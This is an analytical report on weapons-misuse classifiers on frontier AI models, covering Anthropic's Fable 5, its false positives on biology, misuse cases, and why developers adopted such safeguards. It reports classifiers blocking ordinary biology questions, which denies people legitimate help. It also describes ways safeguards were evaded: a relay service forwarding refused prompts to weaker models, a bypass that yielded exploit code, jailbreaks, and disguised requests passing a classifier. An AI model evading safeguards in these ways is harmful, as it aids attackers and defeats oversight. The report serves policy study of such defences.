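A classifier may protect very little if a blocked user can download a similar model without one. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. Switching models may also take little effort, since one relay service has already forwarded blocked prompts to other models. On this view, a classifier on a closed model delays access to a given ability by about six months, while its false positives continue to obstruct legitimate users.

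Legitimate users may switch to open-weight models when classifiers block their work. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, used them to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that Claude's safeguards had wrongly flagged the company's defensive work as an attack. A biologist whose harmless questions Claude blocks has the same incentive to switch.

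CAISI's six-month figure combines results in mathematics, software, science and cybersecurity, but it does not include tests of weapons-related biology. Exam questions are also a poor guide to whether a model can help a novice in a laboratory. RAND's finding that open-weight models are comparable to frontier models suggests that the gap in biology is also small, but even a small gap could matter. If the most dangerous help depends on abilities that only the best closed models have, classifiers on those models still protect abilities that attackers cannot get by downloading a model.

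OpenAI's threshold for High capability measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, so a closed model can require safeguards even if an open-weight model offers the same help. With gpt-oss, OpenAI gave existing models much more weight. If it applied that reasoning to its closed models, each advance in open-weight models would weaken the case for its classifiers.

A classifier can still stop people who would not make the switch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, although highly motivated attackers remain a concern. This matters because the thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI concern people with limited expertise. But an attacker may not have to remove the safeguards, because other people have already published thousands of modified models that no longer refuse. Running a large model takes expensive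 hardware. A novice can avoid this by using a cloud service, but the company that provides it can choose to run a classifier.

Closed services also give their developers a chance to notice someone preparing an attack. According to CBS News, Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could not have detected this if those people had used a downloaded model from the start. Closed models are also vulnerable. The Next Web reported that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but xAI and Google can at least fix those models.

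A RAND report published in August 2026 treats restrictions on information as one layer of defence among several. Losing access to information and materials might stop a lone actor with few resources, but a well-funded group could probably find another way. The report therefore also recommends screening sales of biological materials and preparing to respond rapidly to outbreaks. Its nine measures include safeguards for open-weight models.

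Developers disagree about whether to keep releasing open-weight models. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged real risks but argued that open models help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities. The companies' argument is strongest for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often repair it within days. A new vaccine takes much longer to develop, so open access to a model that can help with pathogens gives defenders less of an advantage.

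## Classifiers on Anthropic's 2026 models and their effect on researchers

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model whose classifiers blocked almost every question about biology. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow range of weapons-related requests, and the company was no longer certain that this was enough for its most capable models. Users, including scientists, complained. In August Anthropic relaxed the restrictions on everyday questions, but Fable 5 still blocks professional biology research.

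### One model with two sets of safeguards

In April Anthropic had released an earlier model of similar ability, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of organisations that defend critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said a general release would have to wait for stronger safeguards. On 9 June it released the successor in two versions. Fable 5 is for general use, while Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed. At first only the Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5.

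When a classifier fires on Fable 5, the system sends the request to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was far better for the user than a refusal. This fallback makes each false positive less disruptive, so the company could accept many more of them.

The weaker model, Opus 4.8, also has classifiers. Anthropic states in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that all its recent frontier models run ASL-3 classifiers against harmful chemical and biological use. A student's question about cell division could set off the broad classifier on Fable 5 and still get a full answer from Opus 4.8. A request for help with a chemical or biological weapon should also set off the ASL-3 classifiers, so neither model would answer it.

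Fable 5's classifiers also have an unusually wide "safety margin", Anthropic's term for requests that it blocks even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. If the classifier scores how harmful each request looks, a wider margin means a lower cut-off. Suppose an attacker disguises a harmful request so that its score falls from 0.9 to 0.6. A cut-off of 0.7 would let the disguised request through, but a cut-off of 0.4 would block it. The lower cut-off would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.7.

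Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to help it find attacks spread over many requests. It has since loosened this rule. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible customers can use the September update with no data retention until a new system that stores the data under their control is ready.

### CB-1, CB-2 and the breadth of the biology classifier

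Anthropic now has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's later decision on Mythos 5.1, describes CB-1 as significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold without nuclear and radiological weapons. According to MCNAIR, the CB-2 assessment is about whether a model can substitute for expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work.

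Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic made the biology classifier so broad mainly out of concern about these attackers. It had designed its ASL-3 safeguards largely around novices, who would need guidance at many points and might have trouble hiding what they wanted. A well-funded group with trained staff can ask for help with one difficult step and make it look like ordinary research. Anthropic was also concerned that its models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 and related models did better than specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic noted that the property they predicted was the simplest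 of its kind, so the test is limited evidence about harder tasks.

Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It chose to block nearly all of biology so that people in other fields could use the model sooner.

The fallback model can also be dangerous. By August, Fable 5 was sending blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic also treats as having reached CB-1. Switching to Opus 5 removes the extra help that Fable 5 could give an expert, but it does much less to stop a novice who wants to make a known weapon. Protection against such novices still depends on the ASL-3 classifiers and the model's own refusals.

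### The 2026 policy rewrite

Anthropic's 2025 policy required ASL-3 safeguards or an equivalent for the release of a model near the weapons threshold. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which Anthropic says quantify the risk across all its deployed models.

Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. The 2025 policy already had a narrower exception relating to rivals. In April Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. This freedom is weaker than a commitment because outsiders cannot hold the company to it.

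Anthropic then revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on 26 May, two weeks before it released Fable 5. It said that the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about. That may be true, but changing the threshold shortly before making a close decision about it makes outside checks more important. MCNAIR has urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments.

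### The cyber classifiers and the June suspension

Anthropic tried to distinguish between requests more finely in cybersecurity than in biology. It sorts cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. It aims to block prohibited uses and high-risk professional work, such as testing a company's defences by trying to break in. It allows many lower-risk tasks but blocks a large share of them as a safety margin.

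| | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked on Fable 5 at launch | Offensive work, plus a margin of lower-risk and harmless tasks | Most requests |
| Exempt users at launch | Glasswing partners, through Mythos 5 | None yet; Anthropic promised access for some researchers "in the coming weeks" |
| Attack tests in the launch announcement | Over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without a universal jailbreak, though UK AISI had made progress towards one | None reported |
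| Role in the suspension | A reported bypass led to it | No known role |

Fable 5 was available for three days before Anthropic suspended it. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that required the company to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

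The government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. The dispute therefore involved the cyber classifiers, but biologists also lost access for 19 days because of it.

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers very little, because other models, including several weaker ones, found the same vulnerabilities when it tested them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quoted Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who had read the Amazon report because Anthropic shared it with her. She thought the government's response was out of proportion to the research. The comparison with weaker models is better evidence than her opinion, because other people can repeat it.

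Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding work. Even a minor bypass can therefore lead to more false positives if a government treats it as serious.

### Five biological cases

Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 gives some evidence of how the classifiers perform against real users. According to Business Standard (2026), the report describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons development. These users appear to have been trained researchers or people working for research institutions, so they were closer to the well-resourced attackers Anthropic worried about in June than to novices.

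| Work | What the classifiers did | What Claude provided |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application for research to make a virus more transmissible | Blocked the request | No help reported with the blocked request |
| Planning of bird flu research | Kept the researcher from the more capable models | Data analysis, study planning and writing, from weaker models |
| Grant application for research on poxviruses | Did not block it | A complete application in about an hour |
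| Design of medicines based on venoms | No block reported | A catalogue of compounds and a system for improving them |
| Computer-based redesign of toxins | No block reported | Help with several projects and progress reports |

In the first case, the application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic connected the work to a military research institute. The request came through a relay service, which let people use Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude rejected a prompt, the service automatically sent it to other companies' models, chosen for their weaker safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator later returned under new identities.

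The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. This fits Anthropic's assumption that serious work requires prolonged help, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic judged that the weaker models provided only limited uplift and did not do expert-level biology. If that is right, the classifiers did much of what the company wanted, even though they did not stop the project.

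The poxvirus case is more worrying. The grant application presented the research as a way to weaken viruses, which is a standard part of making vaccines, and the classifier let it through. Anthropic warned that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen a virus. The user needed only about an hour, which left little time to detect the work in progress. The model was Opus 5, which handles the biology requests that Fable 5 blocks, so Fable 5's broad classifier would not have stopped this user. A grant application is still a long way from a weapon, and this one may have described legitimate research.

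Anthropic banned the account in the venom case for evading its regional restrictions. In the toxin case, it became suspicious partly because progress reports did not clearly identify the biological agents. In both cases the company relied on information about the user and the wider project, which a classifier cannot get from a single exchange.

The company also reviewed 30 days of activity connected to institutions in states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them civilian. It did not name the countries or institutions, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation. It did not claim that any of the five cases made a biological attack imminent.

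### The cost to biologists

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it reported that the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. On a service with 10 million sessions a day, that could be up to 500,000 sessions, compared with about 5,000 blocks under the system Anthropic had tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one session can contain many requests and the Fable 5 figure also covers cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model. The Fable 5 figure includes requests that Anthropic meant to block, so the false-positive rate is lower.

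The share was far higher than average for biologists because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, as it later acknowledged.

Complaints resumed as soon as Fable 5 returned in July. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected posts from users whose questions about caterpillars and mitochondria had set off the safeguards. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, posted a screenshot in which the model apparently declined to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. He called the safeguards nonsense and said he would not waste any more time on the model.

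An anonymous biologist wrote *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post for Cremieux, while Fable 5 was offline. The biologist said the safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and thought that a past interest in biology might be enough to make the model refuse everything. The biologist also accused Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk without good public evidence that it understood biology, and feared these claims would lead governments to impose similar restrictions on every model and slow the search for new treatments.

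Screenshots and an anonymous essay cannot show how often the classifiers made mistakes, because people rarely post about questions that received ordinary answers. But Anthropic agreed with its critics' main point. It said at launch that the biology safeguards were overly broad, and it conceded in its August post that the restrictions would frustrate legitimate users.

Anthropic defended the decision by saying that medical research is hard to separate from weapons work. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A skilled attacker can therefore disguise a dangerous project as medical research. The company considered temporary frustration acceptable because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

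Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company expected the largest improvement in everyday health questions, education and clinical work.

The 85% reduction covers all fallbacks, not only false positives. If 90 of every 100 fallbacks had been mistakes and the update removed 85 of those, five mistakes and ten correct fallbacks would remain, and precision would rise from 10% to 67%. But the total could fall by the same amount if the update also let some dangerous requests through, which would make the classifier less safe. Anthropic said it had checked that the new version still generally fired on harmful content and dual-use research, but it gave no recall figure.

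The update did little for research biologists. Fable 5 still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic admitted that it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newer cyber safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because users are now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has made no equivalent change for biology and is instead relying on access programmes for people it has vetted.

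Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives professionals more permissive safeguards. It is also working with the US government on access to the most capable models for biological research. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that the first participants have enrolled, but other biologists and chemists are limited to Opus models for now. In June the company had promised some researchers access within weeks. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it still expected to open enrolment for scientists "soon".

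Vetting is probably the best way to reduce false positives for professionals, since a classifier cannot determine from a question about a virus whether the person asking works in a vaccine laboratory. However, vetting favours researchers at established institutions, because independent scientists and small companies may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate. Institutional affiliation also seems to be insufficient proof of legitimacy, since several of the projects in the five misuse cases had ties to recognised research organisations.

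### Whether the danger is established

These drawbacks are easier to justify if language models help people make biological weapons. Two studies published in February 2026 tested whether models help novices with biological work, with very different results.

Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in a laboratory with 153 novices. Some could use language models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. If the groups were almost equal in size, that is about four people and five people respectively.

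The result is good evidence that models available in mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is weak evidence against a smaller effect, because few people in either group finished. If language models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. The participants with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant.

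Zhang and colleagues tested novices on computer-based biological tasks. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often scored even higher, which suggests that the novices were not getting the best help available.

The studies are compatible because they measured different things. A model can supply a correct answer on a computer, but a novice must still handle the equipment and notice when a sample looks wrong. Laboratory skill therefore seems to have been a barrier for novices in 2025. The barrier may be lower with the much more capable models of 2026, but the laboratory trial cannot show by how much.

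Neither study tests Anthropic's main argument for the broad classifier on Fable 5, which concerns well-resourced attackers. Such attackers could already have laboratory skills and need help with design or analysis, where Zhang and colleagues found that models were strong. As evidence of the threat, Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The assessment supports the claim that dangerous users exist, but it does not measure how much Fable 5 would help them.

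The evidence on that point comes mostly from Anthropic's own tests. The five misuse cases show that state-linked researchers want access to its models, but Anthropic estimated that the uplift in the bird flu case was limited. A trial of trained biologists working with and without an unrestricted model would be more informative than another study of novices. It could show whether a classifier this broad prevents enough harm to justify keeping researchers from using the model.

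## Whether thresholds or regulation explain the timing

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all introduced or first disclosed classifiers or similar protections against weapons misuse between April and August 2025. No law required the earliest of these systems. Capability thresholds explain Anthropic's decisions well and OpenAI's fairly well. They can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI put safeguards on o3 before it treated any model as having High capability, and xAI put them on Grok 4 without declaring that it had crossed a threshold.

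### What the public rules required

| Rule | Dates | Legal force | Content on filtering inputs or outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Voluntary | None |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | Binding duties to report | None in its sections on AI safety and CBRN threats, apart from federal work on "model guardrails" |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Voluntary | None; the nearest phrase is "modifying system behaviours" |
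| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | A voluntary way of meeting binding duties | "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs", as an example |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in effect from January 2026 | Binding | None; it refers only to "mitigations" |

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023). They promised to red-team their new models, checking among other things whether a model made biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to develop. They also promised to work towards sharing information about attempts to get around safeguards, but did not commit to any particular safeguard against weapons misuse. The commitments covered only models more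 powerful than any then available, and the companies intended them to last until regulation replaced them. The Associated Press noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) that the commitments did not specify who would hold the companies accountable.

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 three months later. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required developers of very large models to tell the government what red-teaming had found, including on biological weapons, and what they had done in response. It did not require them to adopt safeguards. Until officials set a different limit, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating AI models that might present CBRN risks, including possible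 requirements for guardrails. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the order lasted 15 months, which puts its revocation in January 2025, and no model reached the 10²⁶ limit in that time.

In May 2024, 16 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how it would stay below them, and to publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025. Each also promised not to release a model if nothing could keep the risk below a threshold. The commitments mention "modifying system behaviours", which could mean refusal training or a classifier, and leave the choice to the company. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work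 on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed to work on shared thresholds, including for AI's help with biological and chemical weapons.

Of these texts, only the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names filtering as a safeguard. Its safety chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists filtering among eight kinds of mitigation. A company may choose others, but its protection must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), new models had to comply with the underlying law from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not demand information, inspect a model or order a recall until a year later.

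California took longer to legislate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened an expert group, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and applies mitigations. Catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with CBRN weapons but excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. This exclusion brings the definition close to the idea of uplift.

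### The deployments in order

| Date | Model | Protection against weapons misuse | Developer's position on its threshold | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Llama Guard (Meta) | Optional classifier | None stated | US reporting duties |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | Reasoning monitor | Below High | None |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Input and output classifiers | Crossing not ruled out | None |
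| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | No ASL-3 classifiers | Crossing ruled out | None |
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Topic classifier and reasoning monitor | Treated as High without definitive evidence | None |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | The same two-tier system | Main reasoning model treated as High | EU duties begin |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss (OpenAI, open-weight) | No enforceable classifier | Below High | EU duties begin |
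| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google) | Unspecified interventions | Alert level reached, critical level not ruled out | EU duties begin |
| August 2025 (first disclosed) | Grok 4 (xAI) | Input filters | No crossing declared | EU duties begin |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Input filters mentioned | Below the alert level | EU duties |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 (xAI) | New input filter | No crossing declared | EU duties |
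| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Classifiers covering most of biology | Treated as past CB-1 | EU duties, SB 53 |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 (xAI) | Filters | "Sub-threshold" | EU duties, SB 53 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Production classifiers | Treated as High | EU duties now enforceable, SB 53 |

There are at least six possible explanations for this sequence, and each leads one to expect something different.

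| Explanation | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| Threshold crossings | Classifiers arrive with the first model to reach a threshold, and weaker models go without |
| Regulation in force | Adoption follows the start of a legal duty |
| Regulation anticipated | Adoption comes shortly before a known deadline and follows the draft rules |
| A workable technique | Adoption follows soon after the first practical classifier, whatever the model's rating |
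| Imitation | Later adopters resemble earlier ones, and companies with shared advisers or a common industry body adopt at about the same time |
| Liability or scandal | Adoption follows an incident or lawsuit, and companies protect every model that could embarrass them |

The dates alone are weak evidence because several possible causes coincided. In the first eight months of 2025, Anthropic published a workable classifier design, the EU finished its Code, and new models outscored human experts on virology questions. Four developers are also too few for a statistical test. Comparing two models from the same company is more useful, because the law, the technology and outside pressure were the same for both.

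### Threshold crossings

The best evidence that thresholds mattered is that Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day but put classifiers only on Opus 4, for which it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. It could have put the same classifiers on Sonnet 4, and fear of scandal and expected regulation would have given it at least some reason to do so.

Cost may also explain the difference, since classifiers add proportionally more to the cost of a cheaper model such as Sonnet 4. But Anthropic later put classifiers on Sonnet 4.5, and it left Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 in February 2026, a month after announcing a much cheaper classifier system. Capability explains these choices better than cost does, although Anthropic may have seen little point in adapting new classifiers to an old model.

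OpenAI had rated o3 below High, so the monitor on that model fits the threshold explanation only in a looser form, in which companies start preparing when they expect a model to cross a threshold. Three months after releasing o3, OpenAI was treating a product as High. According to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, some companies forecast risk to plan when they will need safeguards, since some safeguards take much longer to build than others.

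The looser version of the threshold explanation is hard to disprove, because a company could have described almost any leading model of 2025 as close to a threshold. It also fails to explain some cases. By June 2025 OpenAI had put early safeguards on many of its other models, which looks more like a trial of the technology than a response to each model's abilities. xAI had no capability threshold for biology or chemistry that Grok 4 could approach.

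Thresholds better explain why companies started using classifiers than why they kept them. Google kept its protections on Gemini 3 Pro after finding that the model had not reached even the alert level, and xAI kept its filters on a model it called sub-threshold. Once a company has built such a system, removing it saves some money and inconveniences fewer users, but the company would have to defend the decision if anything went wrong.

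### The developers' own reasons

The companies attributed their first deployments to their models' current or expected capabilities. xAI cited Grok 4's strong abilities in biology and chemistry, and Google cited the alert. OpenAI expected its models to reach High capability soon, and Anthropic wanted time to refine its safeguards before a model clearly needed them. None gave a legal duty as its main reason.

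Companies have a reason to slant these accounts, since they would rather describe a decision as responsible than admit that they feared a lawsuit or copied a rival. Anthropic's account is more credible than the others because the company committed itself in advance and so could not have invented its reasons afterwards. In 2023 it promised classifiers or something similar for ASL-3 models, and it deployed classifiers with the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

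OpenAI's framework did not require the monitor on o3, so it offers less support for OpenAI's account. Google and xAI left even less of a record, and xAI's draft framework mentioned filters only as a possibility.

### Regulation in force and regulation expected

Binding regulation cannot explain the first deployments. The American reporting duties ended about three months before OpenAI released o3, the EU's duties began more than three months after the release, and California's law took effect later still. When ChatGPT agent came out in July, Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quoted another publication's view that humanity was "relying on the good graces of AI companies".

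Google and xAI fit the EU's timetable better, because they first reported their protections in the month the duties began. But xAI had released Grok 4 in July, and its filters may already have been running. Google also had a separate reason to act, since Deep Think had just reached the alert level. The EU's duties may have affected when the two companies documented their safeguards, but nothing in their accounts suggests that the duties led them to adopt those safeguards.

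Expected regulation is a more plausible explanation for the timing. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared in March, a month before o3, and the final text was due by 2 May. Companies that sold their models in Europe therefore had good reason to prepare during the spring. When the chairs of the safety chapter published the final version in July, they named o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models whose developers had to comply.

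The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI can't be the main reason Anthropic adopted classifiers, because the company first promised them about a year before the European Commission appointed the chairs who led the drafting. The code's third draft also contained no key performance indicators, so it gave companies no numerical standard for a classifier to meet. In the United States, regulation was becoming less likely. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, yet OpenAI and Anthropic still went ahead with classifiers in the spring of 2025.

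The Code may resemble company practice partly because companies influenced it. Its chairs say that they incorporated feedback from AI developers over several rounds of drafting. By early 2025 Anthropic had published its plan for classifiers and its test results, so anyone drafting a list of safeguards then could have taken the idea of filtering from the companies.

Anticipation of regulation is hard to rule out completely as a cause. Some new law has been in prospect since 2023, when the seven companies told the White House that they expected regulation to replace their promises. That expectation may have made them more willing to spend money on safeguards, but it does not explain why Anthropic applied them to one model and not another on the same day.

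### A workable technique

Anthropic's first prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be used in a product. The company published a usable version in early 2025 and deployed classifiers with Opus 4 within four months. OpenAI's monitor depended on reasoning models, which the company had first released only in the second half of 2024.

Developers also had few good alternatives. According to the Frontier Model Forum report, they relied more on safeguards added after training than on removing dangerous knowledge from a model; the safeguards were easier to implement and assess. This helps explain why different companies chose classifiers when their policies didn't specify how to achieve the required result.

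Having a usable technique did not by itself lead companies to adopt classifiers. Since December 2023, Meta had offered a classifier that covered biological and chemical weapons, but it remained an optional tool. Anthropic had its own classifiers in May 2025 but did not apply them to Sonnet 4.

Anthropic says it developed input and output classifiers to comply with ASL-3, so the threshold was part of the reason the technique existed. The large fall in running costs came in January 2026, too late to have caused the first deployments, but it may help explain why companies can afford to keep classifiers on more models.

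### Shared advisers and the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month they promised the White House they would "establish or join a forum" for developing shared safety standards. Three of the four founders were among the first companies to report protections against weapons misuse. xAI was not a founder, but it reported its filters the same month Google reported its protections for Deep Think.

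The Forum's report on safeguards came out in June 2025, after the first two deployments, on o3 and Opus 4, so it could not have prompted them, though private discussions before publication might have. The report describes content filters, language models with written instructions, specially trained classifiers and linear probes as measures that members were already using or researching. It may have helped spread the practice to others.

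The report also states that the Forum's members typically use capability thresholds to trigger safeguards. The Forum has published a separate taxonomy of safeguards against biological misuse. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2*, the taxonomy includes input and output monitoring, identity checks and staged releases.

Companies also share outside advisers. SecureBio tested OpenAI's models and helped xAI identify the critical steps in making a weapon. UK AISI and FAR.AI have attacked systems from both OpenAI and Anthropic. This overlap might explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all assume that an attacker would need help over a long period, but they could also have reached that view separately.

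Some of the people involved wanted companies to copy one another. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it hoped its policy would "offer an example of a framework that others might draw inspiration from". Nikki Teran, an adviser at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), recommended OpenAI's approach to other developers. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she praised the decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence. She also mentioned OpenAI's July 2025 biodefence summit for government researchers and nonprofit organisations.

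Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI chose noticeably different designs, so they do not appear to have copied each other's systems. OpenAI could have learned from Anthropic's published research, but it deployed its monitor a month before Anthropic deployed anything comparable. If companies imitated each other, they copied the general idea of using classifiers. This is most plausible for Google and xAI, which acted after Anthropic and OpenAI, but there is no direct evidence for it.

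### Liability and scandal

Fear of a scandal would give a company good reason to keep its chatbot from helping a terrorist, but such fears are hard to document because companies are unlikely to publish them. In early 2025, the companies had no known biological attack involving a chatbot to react to. Fear of a scandal also doesn't fit Anthropic's split release very well, because an attack planned with Sonnet 4 would have embarrassed the company as much as one planned with Opus 4, though Anthropic might have thought an attack with Sonnet 4 much less likely.

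OpenAI and Anthropic also announced that they could not rule out that their new products would help novices make biological weapons. A cautious lawyer might have advised against saying so publicly, because a plaintiff could quote the statement after an attack. A company worried about its reputation would also want to avoid publicity like Semafor's headline about bioterrorism. But a warning accompanied by new safeguards can make a company look responsible, and a company that knew of a danger and did nothing would be in a worse legal position than one that tried to prevent harm.

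xAI's case fits this explanation better than the others do. The company released Grok 4 without a safety report, attracted criticism for it, and published a model card about six weeks later that described the filters. Criticism may well have prompted the publication, but it is less clear that it prompted the filters.

### How much of a crossing is a decision

One objection to the threshold explanation is that companies write their own thresholds and decide what counts as crossing them. When each of the four companies first protected a model against weapons misuse, it had not confirmed that any model had reached its threshold. Anthropic decided to give its next leading model ASL-3 protection before it finished testing Opus 4. On this view, companies first decide to use classifiers and then announce them in the language of thresholds.

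Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from OpenAI, which treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as High even though it had done only about as well as o3 in SecureBio's tests. OpenAI's judgement had changed more than the measured ability. Google redefined its CBRN threshold between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic revised one of its own thresholds two weeks before it released Fable 5.

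The companies' judgement was still partly constrained. Opus 4 came much closer than Sonnet 4 to Anthropic's limit for acceptable uplift. If it had scored far below the limit, Anthropic could still have applied ASL-3 safeguards, but it would have struggled to argue that the evidence required them. The rule also put the burden of proof on the company. Without the rule, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 without those safeguards by arguing that nobody had proved it dangerous.

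A threshold of this kind therefore influences decisions but does not determine them. It requires staff to run particular tests and executives to respond to the results, and it gives critics a written standard to hold the company to. It constrains a company more if the company publishes its limits in advance and does not change them while testing a model.

### Government influence on the thresholds

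Another objection is that governments encouraged companies to adopt thresholds, so regulation in a broad sense may have led to the thresholds that appear to explain the timing. Signatories to the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds and publish a framework by early 2025. xAI published its draft framework, which mentioned filters, in February 2025, the month of the French summit. Without the deadline, xAI might have published it later or not at all.

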